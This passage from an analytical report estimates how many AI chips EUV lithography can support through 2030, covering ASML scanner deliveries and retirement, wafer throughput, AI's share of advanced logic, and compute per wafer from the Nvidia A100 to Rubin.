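| Standard scanners delivered | Patel, March 2026 | ASML's plans, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | 85 |
| 2028 | 87 (interpolated) | 110 (under investigation) |
| 2029 | 93 (interpolated) | 110 (assumed) |
| 2030 | 100 | 110 (assumed) |
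| Total | 430 | 480 |

Patel expected ASML to reach slightly more than 100 scanners a year by the end of the decade. ASML may now get there two years earlier, but that would raise the five-year total by only 50 scanners. If the 2028 increase did not happen and ASML stayed at 85 a year from 2027 on, the total would be 405, which is less than Patel assumed. His estimate of deliveries is still reasonable, although he made it before three rounds of good news from ASML.

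High-NA machines are not in these numbers. ASML expects to sell four or five of them in 2026.

### How long a scanner lasts

Nobody knows yet how long an EUV scanner can be used in production, because most are still fairly new. ASML had shipped roughly 320 by the end of 2025, only 85 of them before 2021.

Older types of scanner last a very long time. If 95 percent of the lithography systems ASML sold over 30 years are still in use, and the average one is about ten years old, chipmakers have retired only about half a percent a year. Most of those systems are DUV machines, which are simpler than EUV ones. A scanner still counts as in use if it has moved to a factory that makes much less advanced chips. There is a second-hand market for such scanners, and ASML itself sold 17 used lithography systems in the first half of 2026, though it doesn't say which types.

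There is no public count of retired EUV scanners either, but chipmakers seem to want to keep the ones they have. They were still buying new NXE:3600Ds in 2026, five years after that model came out, and Dassen says sales are ending because ASML will run out of a component specific to that model. Chipmakers are also spending heavily on the machines they own. ASML's revenue from service and upgrades, for DUV and EUV together, rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.3 billion in the third. Many of the upgrades are software and take little machine time, according to a July interview published by ASML (2026), so a factory gains output almost at once.

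An old scanner usually becomes unsuitable for the newest node long before it wears out, because each node needs patterns to line up more precisely with the layer below. Newer models align better and run faster. Fouquet told analysts that new scanners are going to 2 nm production and will go to 1.4 nm next, while many of the upgrades are for machines on earlier nodes. ASML's customers were still adding capacity at 5, 4 and 3 nm in 2026, mainly to meet demand from AI. Successive models can also share a production line. ASML designed the coming NXE:3800F to work alongside the 3800E on the same 2 nm line.

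Chipmakers short of cleanroom space might retire older scanners early, because an NXE:3400C rated at 135 wafers per hour takes up space in which a 3800F could process 260. But while scanners are also in short supply, a chipmaker would more likely move the old machine to another building than scrap it.

The next table starts from 275 scanners, the middle of Patel's range, and adds ASML's planned deliveries under three retirement rates.

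| Scanners at year end | No retirement | 5% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 340 | 326 | 313 |
| 2027 | 425 | 395 | 366 |
| 2028 | 535 | 485 | 440 |
| 2029 | 645 | 571 | 506 |
| 2030 | 755 | 652 | 565 |
| Fewer than with no retirement | | 103 | 190 |

Starting from 250 or 300 instead of 275 changes the first column's result by 25, and the others by less.

A retirement rate of 5 percent removes 103 scanners by 2030, twice as many as ASML's new plans add to Patel's figure. But the ages of the machines make the higher rates hard to believe. At 10 percent, chipmakers would have to retire 190 scanners in five years. If they retired the oldest first, they would lose every scanner shipped by the end of 2022 and a few more, including some less than eight years old. Even at 5 percent, they would retire all 85 machines shipped before 2021 and another 18. If every scanner lasted exactly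 ten years, 85 would be gone by the end of 2030, leaving 670. If they last 15 years, almost none will be gone. The number of scanners working in 2030 is probably closer to 755, the total with no retirements, than to 652, the total at 5 percent, at least while demand stays strong.

Losing the 85 oldest scanners would also reduce output by less than their share of the fleet. They make up 11 percent of the 755 machines, but provide only about 8 percent of capacity if upgrades bring them to 160 wafers per hour and the fleet averages 220.

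### From delivery to the first wafers

A new scanner can't be used until it is installed, and sometimes the factory has to be finished first. ASML's first sales forecast for 2026 had a wide range mainly because ASML didn't know how soon its customers' new factories would be ready.

If installation takes six months, ASML spreads its deliveries evenly over each year, and chipmakers retire no scanners, then about 590 scanners will be working at the start of 2030. These are the ones delivered by the middle of 2029. By the end of 2030, 700 will be working. The average over the year is 645, which is also the number delivered by the end of 2029.

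The delay therefore reduces the year-end count by 110 scanners, slightly more than a 5 percent retirement rate does. If installation took a full year, the average would fall to 590. It would also be 590 if installation took six months and wafers then took six months to become finished chips, because chips finished in 2030 would come from wafers started between mid-2029 and mid-2030.

These averages may be a little high. Dassen says ASML's output rises from quarter to quarter, so more than half of a year's scanners arrive in the second half of the year.

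### From scanners to wafers

At 591,000 exposures a year and 20 exposures per wafer, one scanner can process 29,550 N3 wafers a year, or about 2,500 wafer starts a month. In 2030, 755 scanners could support almost 1.9 million N3 wafer starts a month if all of them were used for N3. Actual production of advanced logic will be far lower because most of the scanners will be used for other work.

The next calculation removes the other uses one at a time. The shares are assumptions, chosen to be roughly in line with the evidence.

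| Step, for 2030 with no retirements | Scanners left |
|---|---|
| In place at the end of the year | 755 |
| Working on average during the year | 645 |
| After a tenth for research | 580 |
| After 40% of the rest for memory | 348 |
| After 60 for N5 and older logic nodes | 288 |

I assigned 40 percent of the scanners to memory because memory accounts for that share of the exposures in Patel's estimate for one gigawatt. The actual share could be higher, since memory makers accounted for 49 percent of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026, though that figure includes DUV machines. If memory factories had half of the scanners, about 230 would remain after subtracting those for memory and older logic, instead of 288. The 60 scanners assigned to older logic are slightly more than TSMC needed for its N5 wafers in 2025.

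At 20 exposures per wafer, 288 scanners can support about 710,000 wafer starts a month. But by 2030 much of this production will be on N2 and its successors, and Harchandani projects 25 to 30 exposures per wafer for advanced logic. With that many exposures, the same scanners can support between 470,000 and 570,000 wafer starts a month.

Scanners used for memory should be subtracted only when counting logic wafers. The 2 million exposures needed per gigawatt already include memory, so an upper limit in gigawatts should be based on all the scanners that make logic or memory.

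The table leaves out idle scanners, although some certainly exist. One cause is that a factory has to buy whole machines. A line that starts 10,000 N3 wafers a month needs 4.1 scanners, so it must have five, and nearly one-fifth of their capacity goes unused. A line that starts 50,000 needs 20.3, so it must have 21, and only about 3 percent goes unused. Scanners also sit idle when etching, testing or packaging can't keep up.

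However, subtracting idle machines would count the same loss twice, because the 2022 average of 345,000 exposures per scanner already includes scanners that were idle, being installed or in a research laboratory. The lower estimate for 2030, 540,000 exposures per scanner, carries those losses forward, so it should be multiplied by all scanners delivered. These average 700 during 2030, which gives 378 million exposures. Applying Patel's rate of 591,000 to the 645 installed scanners gives 381 million. The totals are close, which suggests that his rate already accounts for research and idle time once scanners still being installed are excluded. If so, the table subtracts research scanners unnecessarily, and its wafer numbers for logic and memory together could be about 10 percent higher.

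### Does this match the factories that exist?

We can check the conversion against Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 2025 output. The table shows how many scanners that output would have needed at Patel's rate and at 410,000 exposures per scanner a year, the low end of the estimate for early 2026.

| TSMC in 2025 | Wafers a month | Exposures a year | Scanners at 591,000 | Scanners at 410,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
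| N5 family, 14 exposures | 180,000 | 31 million | 52 | 75 |
| N3 family, 20 exposures | 110,000 | 26 million | 44 | 63 |
| Total | 290,000 | 57 million | 96 | 138 |

At Patel's rate, 275 scanners could make 163 million exposures a year. TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic capacity, yet its N5 and N3 wafers would account for only 35 percent of those exposures. Memory, Samsung, Intel, TSMC's other EUV nodes and test wafers would have to account for the other 106 million, which is implausibly many. With 106 million exposures, memory makers could expose 21 million DRAM wafers a year five times each, which is more wafers than TSMC's capacity across all its nodes. In 2025, many DRAM wafers had four EUV exposures, one or none.

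The lower rate fits better. On the assumptions above, the total number of scanners ASML had shipped averaged about 295 over 2025, and at 410,000 exposures each they would have made 121 million. TSMC's two families account for almost half of these, leaving 64 million for everyone else, which still seems high. Either the scanners made even fewer exposures, or factories ran many more test and development wafers than outsiders can see. In both cases, the scanners in place in 2025 could probably have printed more wafers than their factories could finish.

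The 2026 figures from Chiam and colleagues are consistent with this. They estimate that smartphone chips will use 437,000 N3 wafers that year, out of the roughly 40 percent of N3 output that doesn't go to AI. Total N3 output must therefore be at least 1.1 million wafers, or about 90,000 a month. PC and server processors share that 40 percent, and if they take a quarter of it, the total is closer to 1.5 million. At Patel's rate, 37 to 49 scanners would be enough for these totals. Chiam and colleagues attribute the N3 shortage to a lack of cleanroom space. They expect TSMC to run its N3 lines at more than 100 percent of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by sending wafers to other factories for some layers. Because one node's wafers can be processed on another node's equipment, a scanner count for a single node is less reliable than one for the whole company.

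TSMC doesn't publish its N2 capacity, which was still growing quickly in 2026. At Patel's rate, N2 needs four or five scanners for every 10,000 wafer starts a month, depending on whether each wafer takes 20 or 26 exposures. A line with 100,000 wafer starts a month, nearly TSMC's entire N3 capacity in 2025, would need 41 to 53 scanners. ASML delivers more than that in a year, though at least a third of its new machines probably go to memory makers.

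## How much of the capacity goes to AI chips

Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year assumes that all of the scanners' capacity goes to AI chips. If 30 percent did, the same scanners would support 60 gigawatts a year. Estimates of the actual share in 2025 vary from about 10 to 25 percent, largely because analysts count different things.

### Wafers, dies or exposures

Suppose AI chips take 12 of every 100 advanced logic wafers and phone chips take the rest. If an AI wafer yields 40 good dies and a phone wafer yields 500, AI accounts for about 1 percent of the dies. A capacity estimate should use the share of wafers instead, because a wafer takes the same scanner time however many good dies it yields.

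Counting exposures gives a third figure for AI's share. If the 12 AI wafers need 14 EUV exposures each and the other 88 need 17 on average, AI accounts for 10 percent of the logic exposures. A full count must also include memory wafers, which could raise or lower AI's share. The ceiling formula uses the share from this full count.

### Epoch AI's estimate

The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI calculated the 12 percent in wafers, although it describes the figure as a share of die production.

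Epoch AI starts with the number of chips each designer sold, which it infers mostly from company revenues, and adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It converts chips to wafers using the size of each chip's dies and the fraction that pass testing. For the world total, it scales up its revenue-based estimate of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers to include other manufacturers. It also shifts the dates, because factories make the logic dies months before the finished chips are sold.

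Later versions give slightly lower shares. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the logic share at about 11 percent in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts it at about 10 percent in 2025, up from 7.1 percent in 2024, with Nvidia alone at 7.4 percent in 2025. The estimated number of AI wafers has hardly changed. Twelve percent of the original world total of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers is 384,000 to 420,000, and 10 percent of the revised total of about 3.8 million is 383,000. The revision assumes a shorter delay between making a wafer and selling the chips, so it compares AI chips with a later year's production, which was larger.

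The other 90 percent includes some chips used for AI, as well as those in phones and PCs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* leaves out AI chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and several others, as well as the ordinary processors and network switches that AI data centres need. The remainder, called "Other", includes all of these, along with any unused capacity and any errors in the estimate.

### Enverus's estimate

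Enverus, which sells data and analysis to the energy industry, estimated in June 2026 that AI had taken 20 to 25 percent of the world's EUV exposures in 2025 and would take about 30 percent by 2030. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert 2026), which announced the study, gives a base case of 25 gigawatts of AI chips produced in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. The base case implies growth of about 54 percent a year from 2023, when production was about 1.2 gigawatts.

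A share of 20 to 25 percent of exposures can be consistent with Epoch AI's 10 to 12 percent of wafers, because Enverus counts the whole "AI ecosystem", which presumably includes memory, host processors and switches. The next table shows one set of numbers that would fit both estimates. The logic total comes from Epoch AI's wafer estimates, at 20 exposures per 3 nm wafer and 14 per 5 nm wafer. The memory row and the share for other AI logic are assumptions.

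| 2025 | World exposures | AI's share | AI exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: accelerators from the four designers | 62 million (all advanced logic) | 9% | 5.6 million |
| Logic: other AI chips | (included above) | 6% | 3.7 million |
| Memory | 30 million | 30% | 9.0 million |
| Total | 92 million | 20% | 18.3 million |

Memory contributes about half of AI's exposures, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that 30 percent of memory goes to AI. That figure is plausible. The DRAM forecasts from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM will make up about 9 percent of all DRAM bits in 2026. Since HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit, it would use 22 to 28 percent of DRAM wafers, and AI servers need ordinary DRAM too. Even with these fairly generous assumptions, AI's share only just reaches the bottom of Enverus's range. It would be 15 percent if measured against the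 roughly 121 million exposures that all scanners probably made in 2025, including test wafers.

Enverus's forecast of 25 gigawatts in 2030 is harder to reconcile with the other estimates. Thirty percent of the roughly 380 million exposures available that year is 114 million, enough for 57 gigawatts at Patel's 2 million exposures per gigawatt. That is more than twice Enverus's figure. Enverus may be counting only the chips' rated power, which is about half of what a data centre draws to run them. Its forecast would then correspond to about 50 gigawatts of data-centre power. If the 25 gigawatts is already data-centre power, Enverus expects the whole world to produce little more in 2030 than the 20 gigawatts Patel expects the United States alone to add in 2026, which seems far too low.

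Enverus sells the full study to subscribers, and its public summary doesn't explain how it counts exposures or gigawatts. The study's author, Kearl, also describes each scanner as "multi-billion-dollar" in *Scarcity of the EUV Lithography Machine, Infinite Demand*. That is several times the real price, which gives some reason to doubt Kearl's understanding of the machines. The estimate is useful as one of the few published in exposures, but it deserves less weight than Epoch AI's, whose method and data are public.

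### A source of growth that runs out

AI chip production can grow without any new scanners if chipmakers devote more of their existing capacity to it. Raising AI's share of advanced logic from 12 to 100 percent would multiply the number of wafers used for AI chips by 8.3. If this happened at a constant rate over five years, AI chip production would grow 1.53 times a year, and its share would rise from 12 percent to 18, 28, 43, 65 and finally 100. From the sixth year, it could grow only as fast as total advanced logic production.

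The starting share makes a large difference:

| Share at the start | Share after five years | AI output multiplied by | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% of logic wafers (Epoch AI) | 100% | 8.3 | 1.53 times |
| 12% of logic wafers | 60% | 5.0 | 1.38 times |
| 22.5% of exposures (middle of Enverus's range) | 100% | 4.4 | 1.35 times |
| 22.5% of exposures | 30% (Enverus's forecast) | 1.3 | 1.06 times |

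The eightfold increase applies only to logic. AI already uses about 90 percent of HBM and packaging, so more logic wafers would not become finished accelerators unless those supplies grew too. Memory makers can produce more HBM by making less ordinary DRAM, but Patel says that nobody can quickly convert a logic factory to DRAM, so capacity has to be reallocated separately within logic and within memory.

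No one expects AI chips to take all of the capacity. Enverus expects very little reallocation, and Kearl argues that existing scanners are already committed to chips for phones, cars and consumer electronics, so AI chip output grows mainly when new scanners arrive. Epoch AI thinks advanced logic capacity is easier to shift to AI. It calls advanced logic a "softer constraint" than HBM or packaging in 2024 and 2025, because AI chip designers could outbid other customers for wafers already being produced.

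### Do phones and PCs have anything left to give?

In March 2026, Patel said that no more capacity could be shifted from phones and PCs to AI, and noted that Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK hynix. This seems to contradict Epoch AI's figures, in which almost 90 percent of advanced logic goes to other products.

The two estimates differ partly because they cover different years and nodes. Epoch AI's share covers all the 3 nm and 5 nm wafers made for 2025. Patel was talking about what AI companies could still get in 2026 and later, when most new AI chips need 3 nm. Chiam and colleagues, at Patel's firm, expect AI's share of N3 output to rise from just under 60 percent in 2026 to 86 percent in 2027. That reallocation alone would multiply AI's N3 supply by 1.4 in one year, and giving AI the rest of the node's output would multiply it by at most another 1.16.

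Taken literally, though, Patel's statement is too strong. Around 40 percent of N3 still went to other products in 2026, and Chiam and colleagues describe smartphones as the segment most likely to free up wafers. They calculate that moving a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for phones to AI would allow TSMC to make about 0.7 million more Rubin processors, or 1.5 million more of Google's TPU v7. At Patel's 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt, that quarter would supply about 2 gigawatts, and all the phone wafers about 8. That is a useful addition to one year's supply but small next to a ceiling of 200 gigawatts, so Patel is right that phones on N3 can't provide much of the growth needed by 2030.

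The N3 share also overstates how much EUV capacity has moved to AI chips. Part of the shift at N3 comes from phone makers moving to N2, where each wafer needs at least as many exposures as at N3. When Apple moves a phone chip from N3 to N2, the N3 wafers go to AI chips, but Apple does not necessarily need less scanner time. Patel expects Apple to take most of the N2 wafers made in 2026, close to half in 2027, and a much smaller share after that.

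TSMC's revenue allows a rough estimate of AI's share of all exposures in 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, 3 nm brought in 23 percent of wafer revenue, according to VectorShift's *2025 Q3*. A year later it brought in 33 percent, and total revenue had risen 41 percent in dollars, according to 黃 (2026), *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. Revenue from 3 nm therefore roughly doubled. Unless prices rose a lot, TSMC will make around 2 million N3 wafers in 2026, more than the 1.1 to 1.5 million estimated earlier from the number of phone wafers.

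If AI takes 60 percent of these wafers, it gets 1.2 million, enough for about 22 gigawatts of Rubin-class hardware. Making this hardware and its memory would take 39 to 44 million exposures, depending on how many each DRAM wafer needs. The world's scanners will probably make 145 to 170 million exposures in 2026, so AI's share would be 23 to 30 percent. This leaves out Nvidia's Blackwell chips, made on TSMC's N5 family, which Chiam and colleagues expect to outsell Rubin in 2026. AI may already have reached the share that Enverus forecasts for 2030.

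### Who is losing capacity

Smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue fell from 30 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 26 percent in the first quarter of 2026. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* attributes the first-quarter drop to weak consumer demand. By the second quarter, the share was 22 percent, according to TSMC (2026). Over the same three quarters, the share from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips but also processors for PCs and servers, rose from 57 to 66 percent.

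Most of this change came from growth in computing. Between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's total quarterly revenue rose by 28 percent in Taiwan dollars. Its smartphone revenue fell by only about 6 percent (about 18 billion Taiwan dollars), some of which may be seasonal, while its revenue from high-performance computing rose by almost half (about 274 billion). Revenue isn't the same as wafers, especially when prices change, but these figures suggest that AI has so far grown mainly through additional output, which favours Enverus on this point.

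Apple has the most to lose in advanced logic. Epoch AI thinks Apple probably used more N3 wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers combined. Patel expects TSMC to become less accommodating to Apple, but not to push it out. Apple usually orders about 10 percent more than it needs and cuts back during the year, and TSMC could allocate it less from the start. TSMC could also ask Apple to reserve and pay for capacity years ahead, as Nvidia, Amazon and Google do. AI companies can't take over Apple's N2 wafers at short notice anyway, because designing a chip for a new node takes more than a year.

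Makers of cheap phones are losing out mainly because memory has become more expensive. Patel estimates that the price of DRAM has tripled, adding about $100 to the cost of an iPhone's memory. Cheaper phones have thinner margins to absorb such an increase, and analysts at Patel's firm report that Xiaomi and Oppo are cutting their low-end and mid-range volumes by half. Patel projects that worldwide smartphone sales will fall from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026, a drop of 27 percent, and to 500 to 600 million in 2027. Chiam and colleagues, writing the same month, see signs of a much smaller decline in 2026, in the low double digits in percentage terms.

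If phone and PC sales fell, memory makers could use the freed wafers to make HBM for AI chips, but they would get far fewer bits from them. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25 percent cut in consumer shipments would release about 7 percent of the world's DRAM, nearly 80 percent as many bits as all the HBM needed in 2026. Because HBM needs much more wafer area per bit, the same wafers would increase the HBM supply by only 20 to 27 percent. Their base case is a 10 to 15 percent fall in shipments. A 10 percent fall would release about 3 percent of DRAM, and they think memory makers have already planned for a decline of this size.

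## How much AI compute one wafer yields

AI compute can grow if more wafers go to AI chips or if each wafer yields more computing power. Between 2020 and 2026, Nvidia increased the total rated speed of the chips it gets from one wafer about 55-fold. At a fixed arithmetic precision, the increase is only about sixfold.

Three numbers determine the yield of a wafer:

compute per wafer = dies per wafer × share that work × operations per second per die

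A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. The H100's die measures about 814, a size implied by the performance figures in AI 2027, so 87 would fit by area alone. A common approximation allows for the partial dies at the round edge:

dies per wafer ≈ wafer area ÷ A − π × 300 ÷ √(2A), where A is the die's area in mm²

This gives about 63 H100 dies per wafer. The table assumes that 70 percent of the dies work, near the middle of Epoch AI's range of 50 to 85 percent. Designers raise this share by adding spare circuits. For example, Nvidia's Vera CPU is printed with 91 cores but uses only 88, so a die with a defective core can still work.

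A die's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Shorter numbers are faster to process because they need smaller circuits and less data traffic, but they are less precise. The table gives speeds for all four chips at 16 bits and at the shortest floating-point format each one supports. One PFLOP/s is a quadrillion floating-point operations per second.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
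|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Node | N7 | N5 family | N5 family | N3 |
| Compute dies per chip | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Area of each die (mm²) | 826 | 814 | about 800 | up to 858 |
| Dies per wafer | 62 | 63 | 65 | 60 |
| Working chips per wafer | 43 | 44 | 23 | 21 |
| PFLOP/s per chip, 16-bit | 0.312 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 4 |
| PFLOP/s per chip, best format | 0.312 (16-bit) | 1.98 (8-bit) | 10 (4-bit) | 35 (4-bit) |
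| **PFLOP/s per wafer, 16-bit** | 13.4 | 44 | 58 | 84 |
| **PFLOP/s per wafer, best format** | 13.4 | 87 | 230 | 735 |

The B200 speeds are for the version in Nvidia's GB200 systems. Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia, which also advertises 50 PFLOP/s at 4 bits. That higher figure depends on the chip skipping zeros in the data, and *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that many engineers doubt this will work well.

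### Where the growth came from

Part of the gain came from smaller transistors. The A100 has 54 billion transistors and Rubin has 336 billion on about twice the area, so density roughly tripled. Rubin's clock also runs faster, at 2.38 GHz instead of 1.41 GHz, although its rated 16-bit speed is about 8 percent lower than expected from its clock speed and circuits. The table uses the lower, effective gain.

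| A100 to Rubin, per wafer | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | 3.0 |
| Circuit design (more arithmetic per transistor) | 1.35 |
| Clock speed | 1.55 |
| **Total at 16 bits** | **6.3** |
| 4-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit | 8.75 |
| **Total at the best format** | **55** |

The line between density and design is approximate, because Rubin's transistor count includes small input and output dies whose area is left out here.

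Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers would normally make a chip about four times as fast. Rubin gains more because Nvidia widened its arithmetic units only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Its 4-bit speed is 3.5 times that of the GB200, while its 16-bit speed is only 1.6 times as high. Chu and colleagues attribute the 4-bit increase to 1.4 times as many processing blocks, arithmetic units twice as wide, and a clock 1.25 times as fast.

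Gains from lower precision are the least likely to continue. Moving from 4 bits to 2 would at best double the speed again, and accuracy would suffer because each number could take so few values. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) describe a Rubin format that stores a model's weights (its learned numbers) in about 3 bits each. But the chip converts the weights back to 8 bits before multiplying, so the format saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. By their count, the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would fit on four Rubin chips instead of six.

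Faster clocks use more power. The A100 drew about half a watt per square millimetre of compute die. Rubin draws between 1.0 and 1.3 watts, depending on which of two power settings the owner chooses. The higher setting raises a rack's power by 20 percent but its performance by much less, according to Chu and colleagues. Chip designers can still increase speed this way, but each additional operation takes more energy than the last.

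### What N2 and A16 promise

The remaining ways to get more compute from a wafer are density and design. TSMC's targets for its next nodes show how much density can still contribute. In each row, a designer can have the extra speed or the power saving, but not both in full.

| Change of node | Density | Speed at the same power | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | 1.6× (logic only) | +20% | over 30% less |
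| N3E to N2 | 1.15× | +10–15% | 25–30% less |
| N2P to A16 | 1.07–1.10× | +8–10% | 15–20% less |
| N2 to A14 | about 1.2× | +10–15% | 25–30% less |

The 1.6 in the top row isn't comparable with the others, because for its newer nodes TSMC quotes the density of a mixed chip that is 50 percent logic, 30 percent on-chip memory and 20 percent analog circuits, according to *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* from Tom's Hardware. An AI processor with a different mix will shrink by a different amount.

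TSMC says N2P, an improved N2, is 18 percent faster than N3E or uses 36 percent less power, and fits about 20 percent more transistors in the same area (Tom's Hardware gives 15 percent). Adding the gains from N2P to A16 brings density to 1.23 to 1.32 times N3E's and speed to 1.27 to 1.30 times. If designers took the full speed gain, a wafer would provide 1.6 to 1.7 times as much computing as an N3E wafer. If they took the power savings instead, computing per wafer would rise only with density, but each operation would use a little over half as much energy as on N3E.

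These are targets, but there is some evidence for them. In a paper summarised by the VLSI Symposium (2026), TSMC reports that A16 was up to 10 percent denser and faster than N2P on an ordinary processor core. If AI chips on A16 follow Rubin by two to three years, the node change would raise compute per wafer by a factor of 1.16 to 1.31 a year. The gain would be slightly smaller in practice because Rubin uses N3P, which is better than N3E. An A16 wafer may also need a different number of EUV exposures, so compute per exposure could rise by more or less than compute per wafer.

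Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, will stack dies on top of each other. This should make each chip faster, but the extra dies also come from wafers, so stacking does not by itself increase the amount of compute one wafer yields.

### The 1.35 trend

AI 2027's compute forecast assumes that performance per unit of chip area grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which found that the 16-bit performance of AI hardware had risen 36 percent a year. But Epoch AI measured performance per chip, and a chip with two large dies counts as one even though it takes up twice as much of the wafer as a chip with one such die.

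The distinction has become important since 2024. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips rose about 1.5 times a year from the A100 to Rubin, but only 1.36 times a year per wafer, because the later chips have two dies. So 1.35 turns out to be a good description of 16-bit performance per area over those six years. Most of the gain came early, though, with the move from the A100 to the H100:

| H100 to Rubin, over four years | Total gain per wafer | Gain per year |
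|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.9× | 1.18× |
| 8-bit | 4.2× | 1.43× |
| Best format of each chip | 8.4× | 1.70× |

Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 upgrade of the B200, fits the same pattern. It has the same 16-bit speed as the GB200 version of the B200 but is 50 percent faster at 4 bits.

AI 2027 expected Rubin to reach 6 PFLOP/s at 16 bits, 50% more than the real chip. After adjusting for larger dies, it forecast 2.5 times the H100's performance per unit of area, but the actual figure at 16 bits was only 1.9 times. However, the forecast measures compute in total processing performance (speed times the number of bits). On that measure, Rubin is worth 8.8 H100s and has 4.2 times the performance per unit of area, so the forecast was too low.

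For 8-bit performance, 1.35 still seems a reasonable middle estimate to 2030, provided Nvidia and its competitors keep improving their designs. TSMC's process improvements alone would probably give less. A lower number would be more appropriate for anyone who expects 16-bit arithmetic to remain important.

The compute a wafer yields also depends on which chip it is used for, even within the N3 family of process nodes. Chiam and colleagues estimate that the N3 wafers needed for 0.7 million Rubins could instead make 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7. The Rubins would provide 6.2 million H100-equivalents of computing power, while the TPUs, at 2.3 H100-equivalents each, would provide 3.5 million.

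### When operations per second mislead

A chip reaches its rated speed only if data arrives fast enough. To produce the next word for a user, it has to read the language model's weights from memory. With 8-bit numbers, each weight takes up one byte and is used for two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Rubin can do 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second but read only 19.2 trillion bytes, so it needs about 910 operations per byte to stay busy. It must therefore use the same weights to serve roughly 455 requests at once, compared with about 300 for an H100. With fewer requests, part of the arithmetic circuitry sits idle, and a chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory would not help.

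Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, has grown more slowly than computing speed. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that bandwidth doubled about every four years, compared with 2.3 years for computing speed. The same study estimated that AI training achieves 20 to 70 percent of a chip's peak speed. From the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth per logic wafer rose about 2.8 times, while 8-bit arithmetic rose 4.2 times. Nvidia raised its bandwidth target for Rubin from 13 trillion to 22 trillion bytes a second, but Chu and colleagues expected the first chips to reach only about 20 trillion, and Nvidia's current specification is 19.2 trillion.

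Rated speed can also understate progress. Patel compares Blackwell with Hopper, the H100's generation, on two large models that use 8-bit numbers. At 100 tokens (word fragments) a second per user, Blackwell produces about 20 times as much output as Hopper, although its rated speed is only two to three times as high. Both generations use the same process family, so smaller transistors can't be the reason.

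Patel attributes most of the difference to the links between chips. Data moves within a chip at tens of trillions of bytes a second, between chips in a rack at about one trillion, and between racks at about a tenth of that. Large models are split across many chips (DeepSeek used 160 to serve one of its models), and each transfer between chips takes time. Blackwell connects 72 chips in one rack at high speed. Patel also cites the slower transfers between chips as one objection to making AI chips on old 7 nm lines.

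In early tests, Rubin's gain over Blackwell depended heavily on the task. The cloud company CoreWeave ran the model DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production Rubin rack, and Ibarra and colleagues compared its results with their own measurements of Blackwell. Rubin's output per megawatt was about twice Blackwell Ultra's when each user received up to 100 tokens a second, about four times at 200, and 5.4 times at 300. The last ratio is so high partly because Blackwell Ultra can barely run at that speed. CoreWeave advertised a tenfold gain at 150 tokens a second, but it compared Rubin with Blackwell running software from 2025, and Blackwell's software had improved a lot by July 2026.

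How much useful work a chip does at a given rated speed depends on the task. Rated speed is a fair guide for training and for serving many users at once. For fast responses to individual users, memory and the links between chips matter more, and a wafer's worth of new chips can be several times better or worse than its rated speed would indicate.

### Gigawatts and computation

A ceiling measured in gigawatts can change without a proportional change in the amount of computation the chips can do. If a designer halved a chip's power use without changing its size or speed, the same wafers would fill half as many gigawatts of data centre. Patel's ceiling would drop from 200 gigawatts to 100, but the total computation the chips could do would stay the same. If the designer instead doubled the power use to gain 30 percent more speed, the ceiling in gigawatts would double, while total computation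 would rise by only 30 percent.

Actual chips have done some of both. Rubin racks hold 72 GPUs and draw 180 to 220 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can power 330,000 to 400,000 GPUs, not counting cooling. Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 GPUs, or 400,000 per gigawatt, which matches the upper figure. The table counts only the wafers for the GPUs' compute dies.

| For one gigawatt | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
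|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 690,000 | 480,000 | 330,000–400,000 |
| Wafers for GPU compute dies | 16,000 | 21,000 | 16,000–19,000 |
| Million H100-equivalents | 0.69 | 1.2 | 2.9–3.5 |

A gigawatt of Rubin GPUs takes about as many wafers as a gigawatt of H100s, but provides four to five times as much computing. Patel's 200 gigawatts could power 138 million H100s. If Rubins used that power instead, they would provide as much computing as 580 to 710 million H100s, around 40 times the total that chip companies had delivered by January 2026.

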